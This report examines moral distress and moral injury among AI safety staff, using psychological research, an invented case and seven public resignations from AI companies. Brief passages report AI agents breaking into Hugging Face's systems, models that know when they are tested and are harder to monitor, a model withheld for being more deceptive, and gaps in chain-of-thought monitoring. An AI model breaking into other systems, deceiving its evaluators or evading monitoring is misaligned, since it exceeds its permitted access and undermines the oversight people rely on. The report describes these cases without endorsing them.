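# Mental strain and moral injury among AI safety staff who think their employers underinvest in safety

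## What moral injury means and how it could arise in AI safety work

Safety staff are AI company employees whose main job is to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Some do alignment research, looking for ways to make a system pursue the aims its developers intend. Others test new models for dangerous abilities before release, build safeguards against misuse, or prepare for severe risks such as a system escaping human control. Many work at frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general models.

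Many AI safety staff joined their companies to influence, from inside, a technology they consider dangerous. They reason roughly that somebody will build very powerful AI anyway, so careful people should work where it is built. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who announced his departure from Anthropic in September 2026, criticized this outlook in a post that Fortune (2026) reported. He wrote that staff there understand the risks well and believe that no rival would act as responsibly, so their own company has the best chance of building such systems safely. Zershaaneh Qureshi, introducing an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, wrote that some AI researchers even think there is a chance their technology will kill everyone, and build it anyway. Such accounts cannot establish how common the motive is among safety staff, but it matters because someone who took a job to serve a cause stands to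 lose more than the job when the employer seems to neglect that cause.

The belief that a company underinvests in safety can concern any of five things:

- money, for research, salaries and outside testers;
- computing power, since safety experiments need the same scarce chips as the training of new products;
- staff, both their number and their seniority;
- time, above all the days between a finished model and its release;
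- power to delay, meaning that somebody responsible for safety can hold a release back and not merely advise against it.

A safety team can have enough of one kind of support and too little of another. It may have ample money but no say over schedules, and OpenAI's 2023 pledge of computing power to one of its safety teams did not settle whether that team would get other kinds of support. Whether a company underinvests also depends on how much would be enough, and informed people disagree about that. An employee may suffer over a perceived shortfall that fuller knowledge of the company's accounts would not confirm.

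### Two accounts of moral injury

The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay spent twenty years treating Vietnam veterans at a Boston clinic. He based his idea of moral injury on their stories and on Homer's *Iliad*, in which King Agamemnon publicly strips Achilles, his best fighter, of his prize of honour. In *Moral Injury* (2014), Shay wrote that moral injury occurs when a leader with a rightful claim to obedience betrays "what's right" and a great deal is at stake. In this account, the soldier is the person wronged. Shay thought such a betrayal could destroy a person's capacity for trust and replace it with a lasting expectation that others will harm and humiliate them.

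Litz, Stein and colleagues (2009), in *Moral injury and moral repair in war veterans*, focus on the soldier's own conduct. They define moral injury as the lasting psychological, biological, spiritual, behavioural and social impact of committing, failing to prevent or witnessing acts that violate deeply held moral beliefs. They also list learning about such acts as a possible cause.

Shay regarded the two accounts as complementary, differing mainly in who commits the violation. He argued that one person can have both forms of moral injury and that either can lead to the other. His example is a Marine who obeys an order to leave a wounded comrade behind. The superior has betrayed what is right, and the Marine believes that he has too. Employees who carry out a decision they believe is wrong are in the same kind of situation, though plainly not one as severe. Under a general definition that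 combines the two accounts, moral injury is lasting psychological, social or spiritual harm from doing, failing to prevent, or being betrayed into something that violates one's deep moral beliefs.

Researchers have given the 2009 definition more weight than Shay's. In one review, 96 of 124 studies cited it, according to *Ethical and epistemological considerations in applying moral injury (MI) concepts*, a paper on refugees. *Moral injury research at a crossroads* (2026) traces a shift in emphasis that accompanied this definition, from relations between people and their leaders to damage inside the individual. The difference matters because therapy is the natural remedy if the trouble lies in sufferers' beliefs about themselves, while better leadership is the natural remedy for a leader's betrayal. That is why Shay described his version as something institutions could act on.

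Both camps distinguish the event from the harm. A potentially morally injurious event is one that could cause moral injury, but usually it does not. *The role of measurement in moral injury care* found that about three-quarters of 645 veterans, health workers and first responders who had been through such an event reported minimal symptoms. Evidence that a company did something its safety staff found deeply wrong therefore shows only that they were exposed to such an event.

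### Moral distress, burnout, betrayal and plain disagreement

Moral distress is the strain people feel when they believe they know the right action but their institution prevents them from taking it. The term comes from Andrew Jameton's 1984 work on nursing ethics. *Moral trauma, moral distress, moral injury, and moral injury disorder* (VanderWeele, Wortham and colleagues, 2025) explains that Jameton distinguished it from a moral dilemma, in which a person cannot tell which course is right. He did so partly for political reasons. He thought talk of dilemmas softened criticism of hospitals by placing the problem in the nurse's mind, when the nurse often knew what ought to happen but could not do it.

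Jameton's distinction is awkward for AI safety, where people often do not know what is right. A researcher who cannot tell whether two more weeks of testing would make a model safer is uncertain, which the original definition does not count as moral distress. VanderWeele and colleagues define moral distress more broadly, as any distress that arises when an experience threatens a person's sense of right and wrong, or of the goodness of self, others or institutions. They treat moral injury as moral distress that persists. The undecided researcher's distress counts under this definition. The narrower definition seems preferable for this workforce, since it separates the complaint "they would not let me do what was right" from "I could not work out what was right".

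Another possible criterion for distinguishing injury from distress is functional impairment, meaning that the person can no longer manage work, relationships or daily life as before. Litz, Plouffe and colleagues (2022) favour this criterion in *Defining and Assessing the Syndrome of Moral Injury*. A researcher who still thinks angrily about a launch a year later, but works and sleeps normally, might count as injured if the criterion is persistence but not if it is impairment.

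Burnout is exhaustion, detachment and reduced effectiveness from chronic work stress. It doesn't require a moral violation, and people burn out even in jobs they consider harmless. A lighter workload may help them but not someone who is ashamed of what the work is for. Burnout and moral injury can occur together, and they look similar to an observer, since an employee who has become cynical and withdrawn might be suffering from either.

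Institutional betrayal is a different kind of concept because it describes an institution's conduct. The psychologists Carly Smith and Jennifer Freyd developed the term in work on universities and sexual assault. It covers harm that an institution does to people who trust or depend on it, including by failing to act. The term fits underinvestment in safety imperfectly, because a company that skimps on testing mostly endangers the public, and its own testers are not the direct victims. It fits better when the company also wrongs the staff member, for example by inviting warnings and then punishing the person who gives one.

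Most disagreements with an employer do not cause moral injury. An employee can think a budget is foolish, say so, and lose the argument without being troubled by it, either because the matter does not touch a deep moral belief or because the decision, though mistaken, was made in good faith on a question where reasonable people differ. Safety staff presumably have many disagreements like this, and counting them as moral injuries would make the concept useless.

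### Measurement and diagnosis

One standard instrument is the Moral Injury Events Scale. In *Psychometric Evaluation of the Moral Injury Events Scale*, Nash, Marino Carper and colleagues (2013) gave eleven statements to Marines about a week after they returned from a war zone, and asked them to rate their agreement with each from one to six. Two statements about trust fitted poorly with the rest, so the researchers kept only the other nine. Respondents say, for example, whether they saw things that were morally wrong, went against their own morals by failing to do something they felt they should have done, are still troubled by that failure, or feel betrayed by leaders they once trusted.

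The answers fell into two groups, one about transgressions by oneself or others and one about betrayal. The same pattern appeared in a separate battalion of 506 Marines. Scores were almost unrelated to how much combat a Marine had seen, which supports the idea that the scale measures something other than danger. Bryan, Bryan and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Moral Injury*, tested the scale in two more military samples and found three groups, with other people's transgressions separate from one's own.

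The statement about leaders would need no rewording for an AI company, and the ones about fellow service members would need very little. Nash and colleagues stressed that the scale records perceived conflicts between conduct and moral expectations and does not measure wrongdoing. It also does not measure lasting harm. Litz, Plouffe and colleagues built the Moral Injury Outcome Scale for that purpose, using interviews with soldiers, veterans, clinicians and chaplains in several countries. Its fourteen items cover shame and loss of trust, and a further set asks about impairment.

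Moral injury is not a formal psychiatric diagnosis. In September 2025 the American Psychiatric Association widened code Z65.8 in its diagnostic manual from religious or spiritual problems to a "Moral, Religious, or Spiritual Problem". The code is in a part of the manual for problems that may deserve a clinician's attention but are not disorders. Mattson, VanderWeele and colleagues write in *Moral, Religious, or Spiritual Problem* (2025) that it may include moral dilemmas, moral distress and moral injury. A notice from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health overstated the change by announcing that the association had officially recognised moral injury as a mental health condition. VanderWeele and colleagues have proposed a "moral injury disorder" for the most disabling cases, though they concede that a diagnosis could bring stigma and draw attention away from the circumstances that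 caused the harm. Litz and colleagues said in 2009 that they were not arguing for a new diagnostic category. *Defining Moral Injury* (2026) observes that even the definition remains open.

### From a promise to an injury

Research on the psychological contract, the set of unwritten promises an employee believes the employer has made, helps to explain how a budget decision might injure someone. Researchers had mostly sorted these promises into economic ones, such as pay, and socio-emotional ones, such as security and belonging. In *Violations of principle* (2003), Thompson and Bunderson argued for adding "ideological currency", by which they meant that an employer can also offer commitment to a cause as part of the bargain. Such a promise benefits a third party. If the company abandons the principle it professed, the employee has a grievance, even though they are still paid and nobody has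 mistreated them personally.

For safety staff, the chain would begin with a promise of this kind. It might be a public statement of the company's mission, a remark by a recruiter, or a manager's assurance that no model will ship before the tests are complete. *Raising Awareness*, an article from the University of Arkansas's Walton College of Business, quotes researchers who warn that organisations may feign commitment to a cause to win employees' loyalty. But a sincere promise could also start the chain if the executive who made it later came under pressure from a competitor's launch date.

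Next the employee perceives a breach. The psychological effect depends on this perception, which can be wrong in either direction. Staff may not see the whole budget, and a company that moves people off one safety project may have put them on a better one. The promise may also have been vaguer than the employee remembers. For example, the company may have said it took safety seriously without saying how many chips it would allocate to it.

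The employee then continues to take part. This step receives less attention than the broken promise but may well be the most important, because it turns someone else's transgression into the employee's own. A tester who believes the testing was inadequate but signs the report anyway has also transgressed. To a lesser degree, so has a colleague whose presence reassures outsiders that the company is careful. The employee's original reason for joining makes it particularly hard to stop taking part. If no rival would behave better, resigning also counts as a failure to prevent harm, so the employee can find reasons to feel guilty whether they stay or leave. Strictly speaking, this is a dilemma, which Jameton's definition does not cover.

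The effects depend on whom the employee blames. Blaming leaders produces anger and distrust, the injury that Shay described. Employees who blame themselves feel guilt or shame. In the 2009 model by Litz and colleagues, guilt is about an act and tends to prompt amends, while shame is about the whole self and tends to prompt hiding. The outcome in their model depends on how the person explains the event. People can usually come to terms with it if they attribute it to particular pressures at a particular time. But those who attribute it to a permanent flaw in their own character withdraw from others, and so miss conversations that might have corrected that judgment. Confidentiality rules at an AI company could plausibly make this worse, since the employee may not be free to describe the event to a friend or partner.

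Moral injury may be more common among people who have acted against their own moral code. *Moral injury in animal care workers* (McNally, 2026) surveyed 291 people in shelters, rescues, veterinary practices and similar places. Among respondents who said they had done, or failed to do, something that violated their moral code, 31.8% reached the published cut-off for moral injury, compared with 12.0% of the others. Shame was associated with difficulty functioning, but loss of trust was not significantly associated with it. A single survey of volunteer respondents cannot establish cause, and euthanising animals is very different from signing a test report. Still, if the pattern held for safety staff, those who carried out a decision they thought wrong would be most at risk, and those who were angry about it but took no part would be at less risk than their anger suggests.

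This sequence can stop at any point. The company may restore the resources, or the employee may learn something that changes their view of the situation or leave before doing anything they regret. This account of safety staff is a hypothesis based on research on other groups.

### An invented case

Suppose a researcher, Nadia, tests new models for their ability to help someone make a biological weapon. She has planned six weeks of tests for the next model. Two weeks before the tests begin, her manager tells her that a competitor has moved up its launch and that she now has nine days for them.

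If Nadia works until midnight for nine days, does the same for the next three models, and ends up exhausted, cynical about the job and slower at it, she has the signs of burnout. She could have them without thinking the releases were wrong, and she would be in much the same state if she had spent those months testing payroll software.

Suppose instead that she is convinced the nine-day version will miss things that matter. She asks for a delay, her manager agrees but has no power to grant one, and the model ships on the planned date. This is moral distress, because she has made a judgment and the institution has stopped her from acting on it. If she only suspects that nine days may be too few, and can see the case for going ahead, it is uncertainty or disagreement. If the next model gets its full six weeks and her unease fades, she experienced real distress but no moral injury.

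In an extended version of Nadia's case, an executive told her when she joined that no model would ship without the full set of tests, and she turned down a university post because of that promise. After the nine days, she signed a summary that described the testing as complete. The executive's reversal and her signature are both potentially morally injurious events. Whether moral injury follows depends on how she responds over the next year or so. The term fits if she comes to see herself as a person who lies when it matters, avoids old friends who would ask about work, cannot trust any manager and can no longer bring herself to run the tests. It would fit even if the model never harmed anyone, because the violation lay in what she believed she was doing. The term does not fit if, a few months later, she sees the episode as a bad decision made under pressure and insists on honest wording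 next time.

Nadia's case would also involve institutional betrayal if the company had told testers to report such worries to a review board, and her manager had marked her down at her next appraisal for doing so.

### Whether the term stretches too far

The concept of moral injury comes from war, so applying it to well-paid office workers is open to objection. Shay's patients had lived through killing and the deaths of friends. Litz and colleagues wrote in 2009 that moral injury requires a transgression that "severely and abruptly" contradicts a person's moral expectations, and a safety budget that shrinks over three quarters is not abrupt. Unlike soldiers, AI researchers can generally quit. Using the term this broadly may also trivialize what veterans went through and make a dispute about corporate policy sound like a medical problem.

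Specialists disagree about how narrowly to define moral injury. In focus groups for *Cross-disciplinary insights on moral injury conceptualization and care* (2026), some experts, notably from military settings, reserved the term for a single high-stakes event with the potential for death or serious injury. Most of the experts rejected that limit. One who interviews veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan said that few of their moral injuries came from traditional combat. Others pointed to chronic pressures that build up, which is closer to what an underfunded safety team would experience.

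Those who carried the term into medicine reply more directly that business rules regularly stop clinicians from giving care they know to be right, and that calling the result burnout misdescribes it. H. Steven Moffic, a psychiatrist, makes this point in Psychiatric Times' *Moral Injuries Make the DSM-5 and Nurses Get a Shout-Out!* (2025), and adds that nursing had taken up the problem before Shay's 1994 book on Vietnam veterans. On this view, the essential feature of moral injury, in war or elsewhere, is having to act against a duty to others on the instructions of an institution one trusted. *A MacIntyrean account of chronic moral injury* extends the argument to bad management in ordinary workplaces.

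The medical reply applies only partly to AI safety. A doctor who cannot admit a patient usually sees what happens to that patient. The harm that a safety researcher fears is mostly in the future, may never occur, and would be hard to trace to one shortened test. Some AI researchers also believe that a management decision could endanger everyone alive, which few clinicians believe. Neither the military nor the medical literature was developed to address harm that a person considers so grave but has so little direct experience of. It seems reasonable to accept that moral injury is possible here, but to hold any particular claim of it to the stricter tests, which require an identifiable event that violated a deep moral belief, lasting harm, and some loss of ability to function.

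### What would show it in this workforce

A first study could reasonably follow McNally's survey and learn from its shortcomings. Participants said whether they had done, witnessed or suffered something that violated their moral code. They then completed the Moral Injury Outcome Scale, including its questions on impairment, and a standard depression questionnaire. At least one such experience was reported by 83.5% of participants, and 18.9% of those scored high enough to count as cases of moral injury. Without the outcome scale, the survey would have produced only the 83.5% figure, which would have been very misleading as a measure of moral injury.

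A study of safety staff would also need to separate the event from its outcome. Respondents would have to tie their answers to a specific event and say which of the five resources was at issue, or the study could not distinguish underinvestment from a bullying manager. The study would need to measure burnout as well. The cut-off scores come from a sample of about 3,000 American veterans, so researchers would need to check them, and probably the wording of the items, through interviews with AI staff. A few of McNally's respondents denied any morally injurious experience and still scored above the threshold, which suggests that a high score alone does not prove a moral cause.

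A survey of AI safety staff could mislead if the people who respond differ from those who don't, a problem known as a selection effect. McNally recruited through social media and professional networks, and people who are suffering may be more willing than others to fill in a long questionnaire about it, or too worn out to try. Researchers would have to reach current and former staff, including contented people as well as angry ones. They would also have to protect respondents' anonymity, because on a small team a job title and start date could identify someone. A comparison group from the same companies, such as product engineers with no safety duties, would help show whether the strain comes from safety work or from working at a frontier AI company. To support a causal claim, the researchers would need to measure the same people before and after a contested decision, so they would have to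 start before anyone knows which decision it will be.

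## What people who resigned have said

Much of the first-hand testimony comes from people who resigned and gave their reasons in public. Seven did so between May 2024 and October 2026. Only Jan Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo and David Robinson, all of OpenAI, strictly fit this report's subject, because they were safety staff who criticized how their employer handled safety. Mrinank Sharma led a safety team at Anthropic but made no specific accusation against the company. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over advertising, and Alex Turner left Google DeepMind over a military contract. Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher quoted earlier, worked on training models. These other cases are still somewhat relevant because they also involve people who cared about the purpose of their work and lost confidence in their employer.

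### Leike and Kokotajlo, 2024

Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned in May 2024 and explained why in a series of posts on X. He and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had led the Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Leike wrote that he had joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place in the world to do this research. The breach he alleged was gradual. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, quote his charge that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and his account of a long disagreement with the company's leaders about its core priorities, which had finally "reached a breaking point". He added that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, a share of which OpenAI had publicly pledged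 to it the year before. An outsider could in principle check this claim, which makes his statement more concrete than most of the later ones.

Leike wrote little about his own state of mind, though he called leaving one of the hardest things he had ever done. He had evidently not given up on OpenAI altogether. In his last post, he told its employees "I am counting on you" and said he believed they could bring about the cultural change the company needed.

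Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X that Leike was right that the company had a lot more to do, and that it was committed to doing it. In a longer post later, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, defended its record and wrote that they might delay a release if a model had not yet met their safety standards.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher, joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024, according to Fortune (2024). He told Vox, in remarks reprinted by The Decoder, that he had joined with "substantial hope" that OpenAI would behave more responsibly as it came closer to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. He said it slowly became clear to him and many colleagues that this would not happen, and he quit because he "gradually lost trust" in the leadership's ability to handle the technology. He refused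 to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left, although he believed that refusing would cost him most of his family's wealth. Another insider, who was not named, told Vox that trust had collapsed "bit by bit, like dominoes falling one by one".

Of the seven, Kokotajlo comes closest to describing the broken psychological contract in Thompson and Bunderson, although he reports a hope of his own and does not point to a promise anyone made him. His loss of trust also sounds like Shay's account of betrayal, but Shay was writing about veterans who could no longer trust anybody. Kokotajlo distrusted particular leaders on a particular matter, which is a judgement, and perhaps a correct one.

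In June 2024 he and other former employees repeated their concerns in an open letter. An OpenAI spokeswoman replied that the company was proud of its record of providing safe and capable systems and believed in its scientific approach to risk. The Decoder reports that most of the staff supported Altman when the board dismissed him in November 2023, and that a law firm's investigation later cleared him. This suggests that the company as a whole had not lost confidence in him, though a small safety team could have.

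### Sharma and Hitzig, February 2026

Mrinank Sharma headed Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, which worked on defences against misuse of the company's models. In February 2026 he posted a farewell letter warning that "the world is in peril" from a series of connected crises, of which AI was one. The phrase was widely repeated as a warning about AI. He wrote that he had come to San Francisco to contribute to AI safety, felt lucky to have done so, and believed he had achieved what he wanted at the company. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* called the letter cryptic and noted that he did not say why he was leaving.

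One sentence in Sharma's statement bears on moral strain. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", in himself as well as in the organisation and in wider society. His statement is unusual among the seven because he includes his own conduct in the criticism. He named no decision, budget or release, so Anthropic had no specific accusation to answer, and a reader can't tell whether he thought the company underinvested in safety.

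Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned the same month and announced it in a New York Times guest essay, "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit." She had once believed she could help the people building AI get ahead of the problems it would cause, but had slowly come to think the company no longer asked the questions she had joined to help answer. Its decision to test advertisements in ChatGPT convinced her to leave. Altman had said in 2024 that he hated ads and that combining them with AI was "uniquely unsettling", so the test contradicted a leader's stated view, though not exactly a promise. OpenAI had said it would label the advertisements clearly and that they would not influence the chatbot's answers.

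Her dispute was about how the company makes money, which this report does not cover. But she also describes expecting to shape a technology's effects and concluding that her employer had lost interest. An employee could have that experience without any disagreement over safety spending.

### Turner's campaign inside Google DeepMind, 2026

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who worked on AI safety, left after Google agreed to supply its AI to the Pentagon for classified work. He objected to the contract, not to Google's spending on safety. But his long essay about it records, month by month, what he tried before he gave up on changing the decision from inside. None of the other six statements includes a comparable record. Turner relied on his own actions, public documents and official communications. He summarised private conversations without quoting them and warned readers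 that they could not verify those summaries. The colleagues he criticises might well describe these events differently.

The promises in his case were public and fairly precise. By his account, Google bought DeepMind in 2014 on the explicit understanding that its technology would never be used for military purposes. In 2018 DeepMind signed a pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and Jeff Dean, now Google's chief scientist, also signed. Google's AI principles of that year ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance, but the company removed those prohibitions in February 2025.

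Turner's first concern, in early 2026, was a different contract. Federal agents had killed at least two people that January, and he learned that Google sold cloud services to the Department of Homeland Security. He wrote to Dean, who suggested emailing Hassabis, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, and the head of its cloud business. He did, and none of them replied. In late February, the Pentagon threatened to penalise Anthropic unless it dropped its contractual limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Turner then tried to keep Google from accepting similar terms.

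Turner posted a call to support Anthropic in an internal DeepMind channel, then wrote privately to the more than 125 people who had reacted with a heart. With a few friends, he collected about 250 signatures in a day or two on a petition asking Dean to do everything in his power to stop a deal that crossed those lines. He had concluded that Google would ignore a hundred resignations by ordinary engineers but could not easily ignore one by Dean. He also sought help outside the company, at a Paris conference on safe and ethical AI, where the organisers announced that they would poll their members on a statement of support for Anthropic. According to Turner, the poll never took place.

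Some of Turner's efforts worked. Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic's case against the Pentagon, and Turner recruited eight of the eighteen DeepMind employees who signed. Senior managers kept telling him not to worry, saying that the leadership shared his concerns and would not agree to a contract for all lawful uses. He thought they were wrong and circulated a memo explaining why he expected Google to give way, but as far as he could tell, it persuaded none of them.

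Turner's main effort was a 25-page proposal, which he wrote on vacation days. It set two standards for government contracts. A human would have to exercise appropriate control over each use of force, and nobody could use the company's AI to turn bulk data into intelligence on people who were not already under investigation. A seven-member review body under the chief scientist would advise on contracts. To make the proposal tolerable to its likely opponents, Turner gave the cloud business two of the seven seats, limited any delay to ten days, and included some provisions he expected to trade away. The main check was a yearly report to AI staff, which would disclose any time executives had overridden the body. An expert in military law told him the proposal was "actually pretty good".

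Turner had lunch with Dean on 17 March and suggested that Dean lead the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They read his message and did not answer. When he asked again, one of them referred him to subordinates, who seemed enthusiastic but told him he would hear nothing for months. He then asked the two senior people to decide whether Hassabis should see the proposal again, and offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions. They read that message too and did not reply.

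In late April, more than 600 employees, including Turner, signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified contracts. On 27 April the press reported that Google had signed one. Turner learned of it from a group chat at 11:45 p.m., and he writes that Google never announced the deal internally. The contract allows any lawful government purpose. It states that the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Turner considers the "should not be used for" clause worthless because it does not bind the government.

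Google's management told staff that access to its commercial models on industry-standard terms was "a responsible approach to supporting national security". Hassabis said in an interview that the world had become more dangerous, that companies like his needed to work with governments, and that Google's principles had not changed and had always required benefits to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Turner answers that a company which decides case by case has committed itself to nothing in advance, and that the explicit prohibitions were gone. The published texts support him on that narrow point. He also reports, in Google's favour, that the company withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest for drone-swarm technology after an internal ethics review, so its review process does stop some projects.

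One part of Turner's argument concerns safety in the strict sense. AI companies look for deception partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. A classified data centre has no connection to Google, and Turner expects that by default nobody there would be trained to do this monitoring.

Turner is more open about his feelings than the others. He writes that anger over the January killings drove the campaign and that he was sometimes scared while running it. Once Google had signed, he could not stay "in good conscience". He had been thinking about leaving since February and would probably have stayed a few more months without the deal. Instead, he writes, "I just couldn't do any more work. My brain said 'no.'" When he next went in, the office felt like an old school where he no longer belonged. He had declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team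 and was unemployed when he wrote the essay.

Jameton meant his narrow definition of moral distress for situations like this one. It is for Turner to say whether his experience amounted to moral distress or to anything clinical, and he uses none of these terms. The essay does establish that he used every channel he could find and mostly received polite delays or no reply, when a flat refusal in March would at least have given him reasons to argue with.

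### Coxon, September 2026

News reports differ on when Jacob Coxon announced his resignation. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, gives Monday. Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) gives Tuesday, and Fortune (2026) gives 8 September, which was a Tuesday. Tuesday is right, based on the identification number of Coxon's first post on X. X encodes the posting time in these numbers, and this one corresponds to 5:04 p.m. on 8 September in California, when it was already 9 September in Europe.

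Coxon had spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He was not one of the safety staff, but his complaint was entirely about safety. Anthropic's reputation for caution helped attract him, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*.

In his seven posts, Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that improves itself. He thought people at Anthropic understood what was at stake, while many at OpenAI did not. He called the decision by people at Anthropic to race anyway "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack". He was hopeful about agreements between American companies to slow down, but less hopeful about preventing a global race. He asked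 researchers still in the labs whether they should keep their heads down because it was "happening anyway".

Coxon narrowed his accusation in an interview the day after. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to get ahead of its competitors. He worried that the race would lead to this later, since people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". He also said that models had become harder to monitor and often knew when researchers were testing them. So his charge is that taking part in the race at all is irresponsible, however carefully a company behaves, not that Anthropic broke a promise. More safety staff or computing power would not have answered his objection.

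He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares were due to vest, and told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. This makes a financial motive less likely, though he still held shares in OpenAI.

Neither company commented immediately. Mint's *'World has to work together...'* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Some of Coxon's former colleagues had already agreed with him in public. Amodei added that Coxon had described Anthropic as the most responsible company and had been criticising the industry's pace, not Anthropic itself. The seven posts only partly support this. Coxon credited Anthropic's staff with understanding the danger, but he also named the company among those "gambling with our lives". Either way, an employer that agrees with most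 of a resigning employee's warning is in an odd position, because the two still disagree about whether to carry on.

Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers tone down their views for the press and "express fear privately". He does not describe his own feelings or health in the posts.

### Robinson, October 2026

David Robinson's essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" appeared in The Atlantic on Saturday 3 October. He had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its Preparedness Framework (which it uses to judge whether a model is too risky to release) and overseen the safety reports for twelve frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. Of the seven, he probably saw most closely what happened between finishing a model and releasing it.

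In *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026), Robinson told NPR he had thought he was helping to build tools for getting work done or managing a calendar, and ultimately "things that would help us to be more human". He said his colleagues were very enthusiastic about AI that would replace people in the economy. After seeing such systems up close, he had come to doubt that this was a good idea.

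He mainly criticizes what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, finding out what goes wrong and then strengthening the safeguards. He told Simon that this had worked well for chatbots, but he thinks it is dangerous for agents that act in the world. He points to July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. He wants the kind of redundancy found at airports and nuclear plants, where one tired mechanic cannot cause a disaster. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his complaint that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he believes is necessary. Of the five resources, his complaint is mostly about time.

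According to Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, Robinson wrote that he could have stayed and pushed for major changes in staffing and culture, but that he and his colleagues were so busy with current projects that they had very little time for anything larger. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports the same passage as saying that he *should* have stayed and fought. Only the second wording expresses self-reproach. Both are second-hand paraphrases, and one is in Romanian, so neither is firm evidence that he felt guilty.

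OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. He said it was also tightening security in its research environments, working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* notes that on 28 September, five days before the essay, OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The head of safety systems reportedly said that the model had done poorly on alignment tests and was more deceptive. The cancellation is evidence that somebody at OpenAI could stop a launch. It does not fully answer Robinson, who was also worried about what capable models do inside the company before anyone decides on a release, as in the Hugging Face break-in.

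### What they describe, and how little of it is about health

The table sorts the seven statements by what each person reports. An entry of "none" means only that the person did not mention that subject in any known public statement about leaving.

| Person | Betrayal by leaders | Guilt about one's own part | Loss of hope | Reported symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike | Long conflict with leaders over priorities | None | Partial; he still urged colleagues to change the culture | None; found leaving very hard |
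| Kokotajlo | Gradual loss of trust in leaders | None | Yes, stated outright | None |
| Sharma | None | Slight; he found it hard to live by his values | Unclear | None |
| Hitzig | Company dropped the questions she came to work on | None | Yes | None |
| Turner | Leaders went back on public pledges | Could not stay in good conscience; regretted one choice in the petition | Yes, for change from inside | Could not work after the deal; anger and fear |
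| Coxon | None; he blames a race | None stated | Partial; hopeful about agreements between companies | None |
| Robinson | None; he blames a culture | Uncertain; reports of his wording differ | Yes, for change from inside | None |

These statements consist almost entirely of judgements about the company or the industry. The last column contains very little, and only Turner describes anything resembling a loss of functioning, in two short sentences that do not say how long it lasted. As far as is publicly known, none of the seven has claimed moral injury, burnout or any diagnosis. Presenting these resignations as evidence of a mental health crisis among safety staff would go beyond what they wrote.

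The resignation statements contain weaker evidence of betrayal than headlines about the departures might suggest. Moral injury in Shay's sense requires wrongdoing by a person in authority, so anger at a culture is not enough. Turner describes leaders breaking a public promise, and Kokotajlo describes losing trust in particular leaders. Coxon and Robinson, however, criticize a race and a culture, and Leike criticizes priorities.

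Guilt hardly appears in the resignation statements, which are among the least likely places for people to express it. In the model by Litz and colleagues, shame makes people hide, and someone ashamed of having approved a bad test report has legal as well as personal reasons not to publish the fact. The absence of guilt is therefore less reassuring than the link McNally found between moral injury and acting against one's own code might suggest. Turner's one explicit regret is tactical. He wishes the petition, which asked for protection from surveillance only for Americans, had asked for more.

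Fear is the feeling that other people who left have expressed most directly. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left OpenAI (Fortune, 2025), wrote that the pace of AI development terrified him and that he wondered whether humanity would survive long enough for the retirement he was saving for. This fear is serious, but it differs from moral injury, which requires that somebody has violated a moral belief. Someone with no connection to any AI company could feel the same fear.

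### Why resignations are a poor sample

People who resign publicly are a small and unusual share of those who object. More than 600 Google employees signed the April letter against classified contracts, but Turner knew of only one other person who left over the deal, a director of Android security named René Mayrhofer. The hundreds who signed and stayed may have minded less, or they may have stayed because of a mortgage, a visa or a belief that they could do more good inside. In the second case, some of them could be under greater strain than Turner was. This record also omits people who leave exhausted and say nothing. Nobody can estimate from seven self-selected people how common any feeling is among safety staff.

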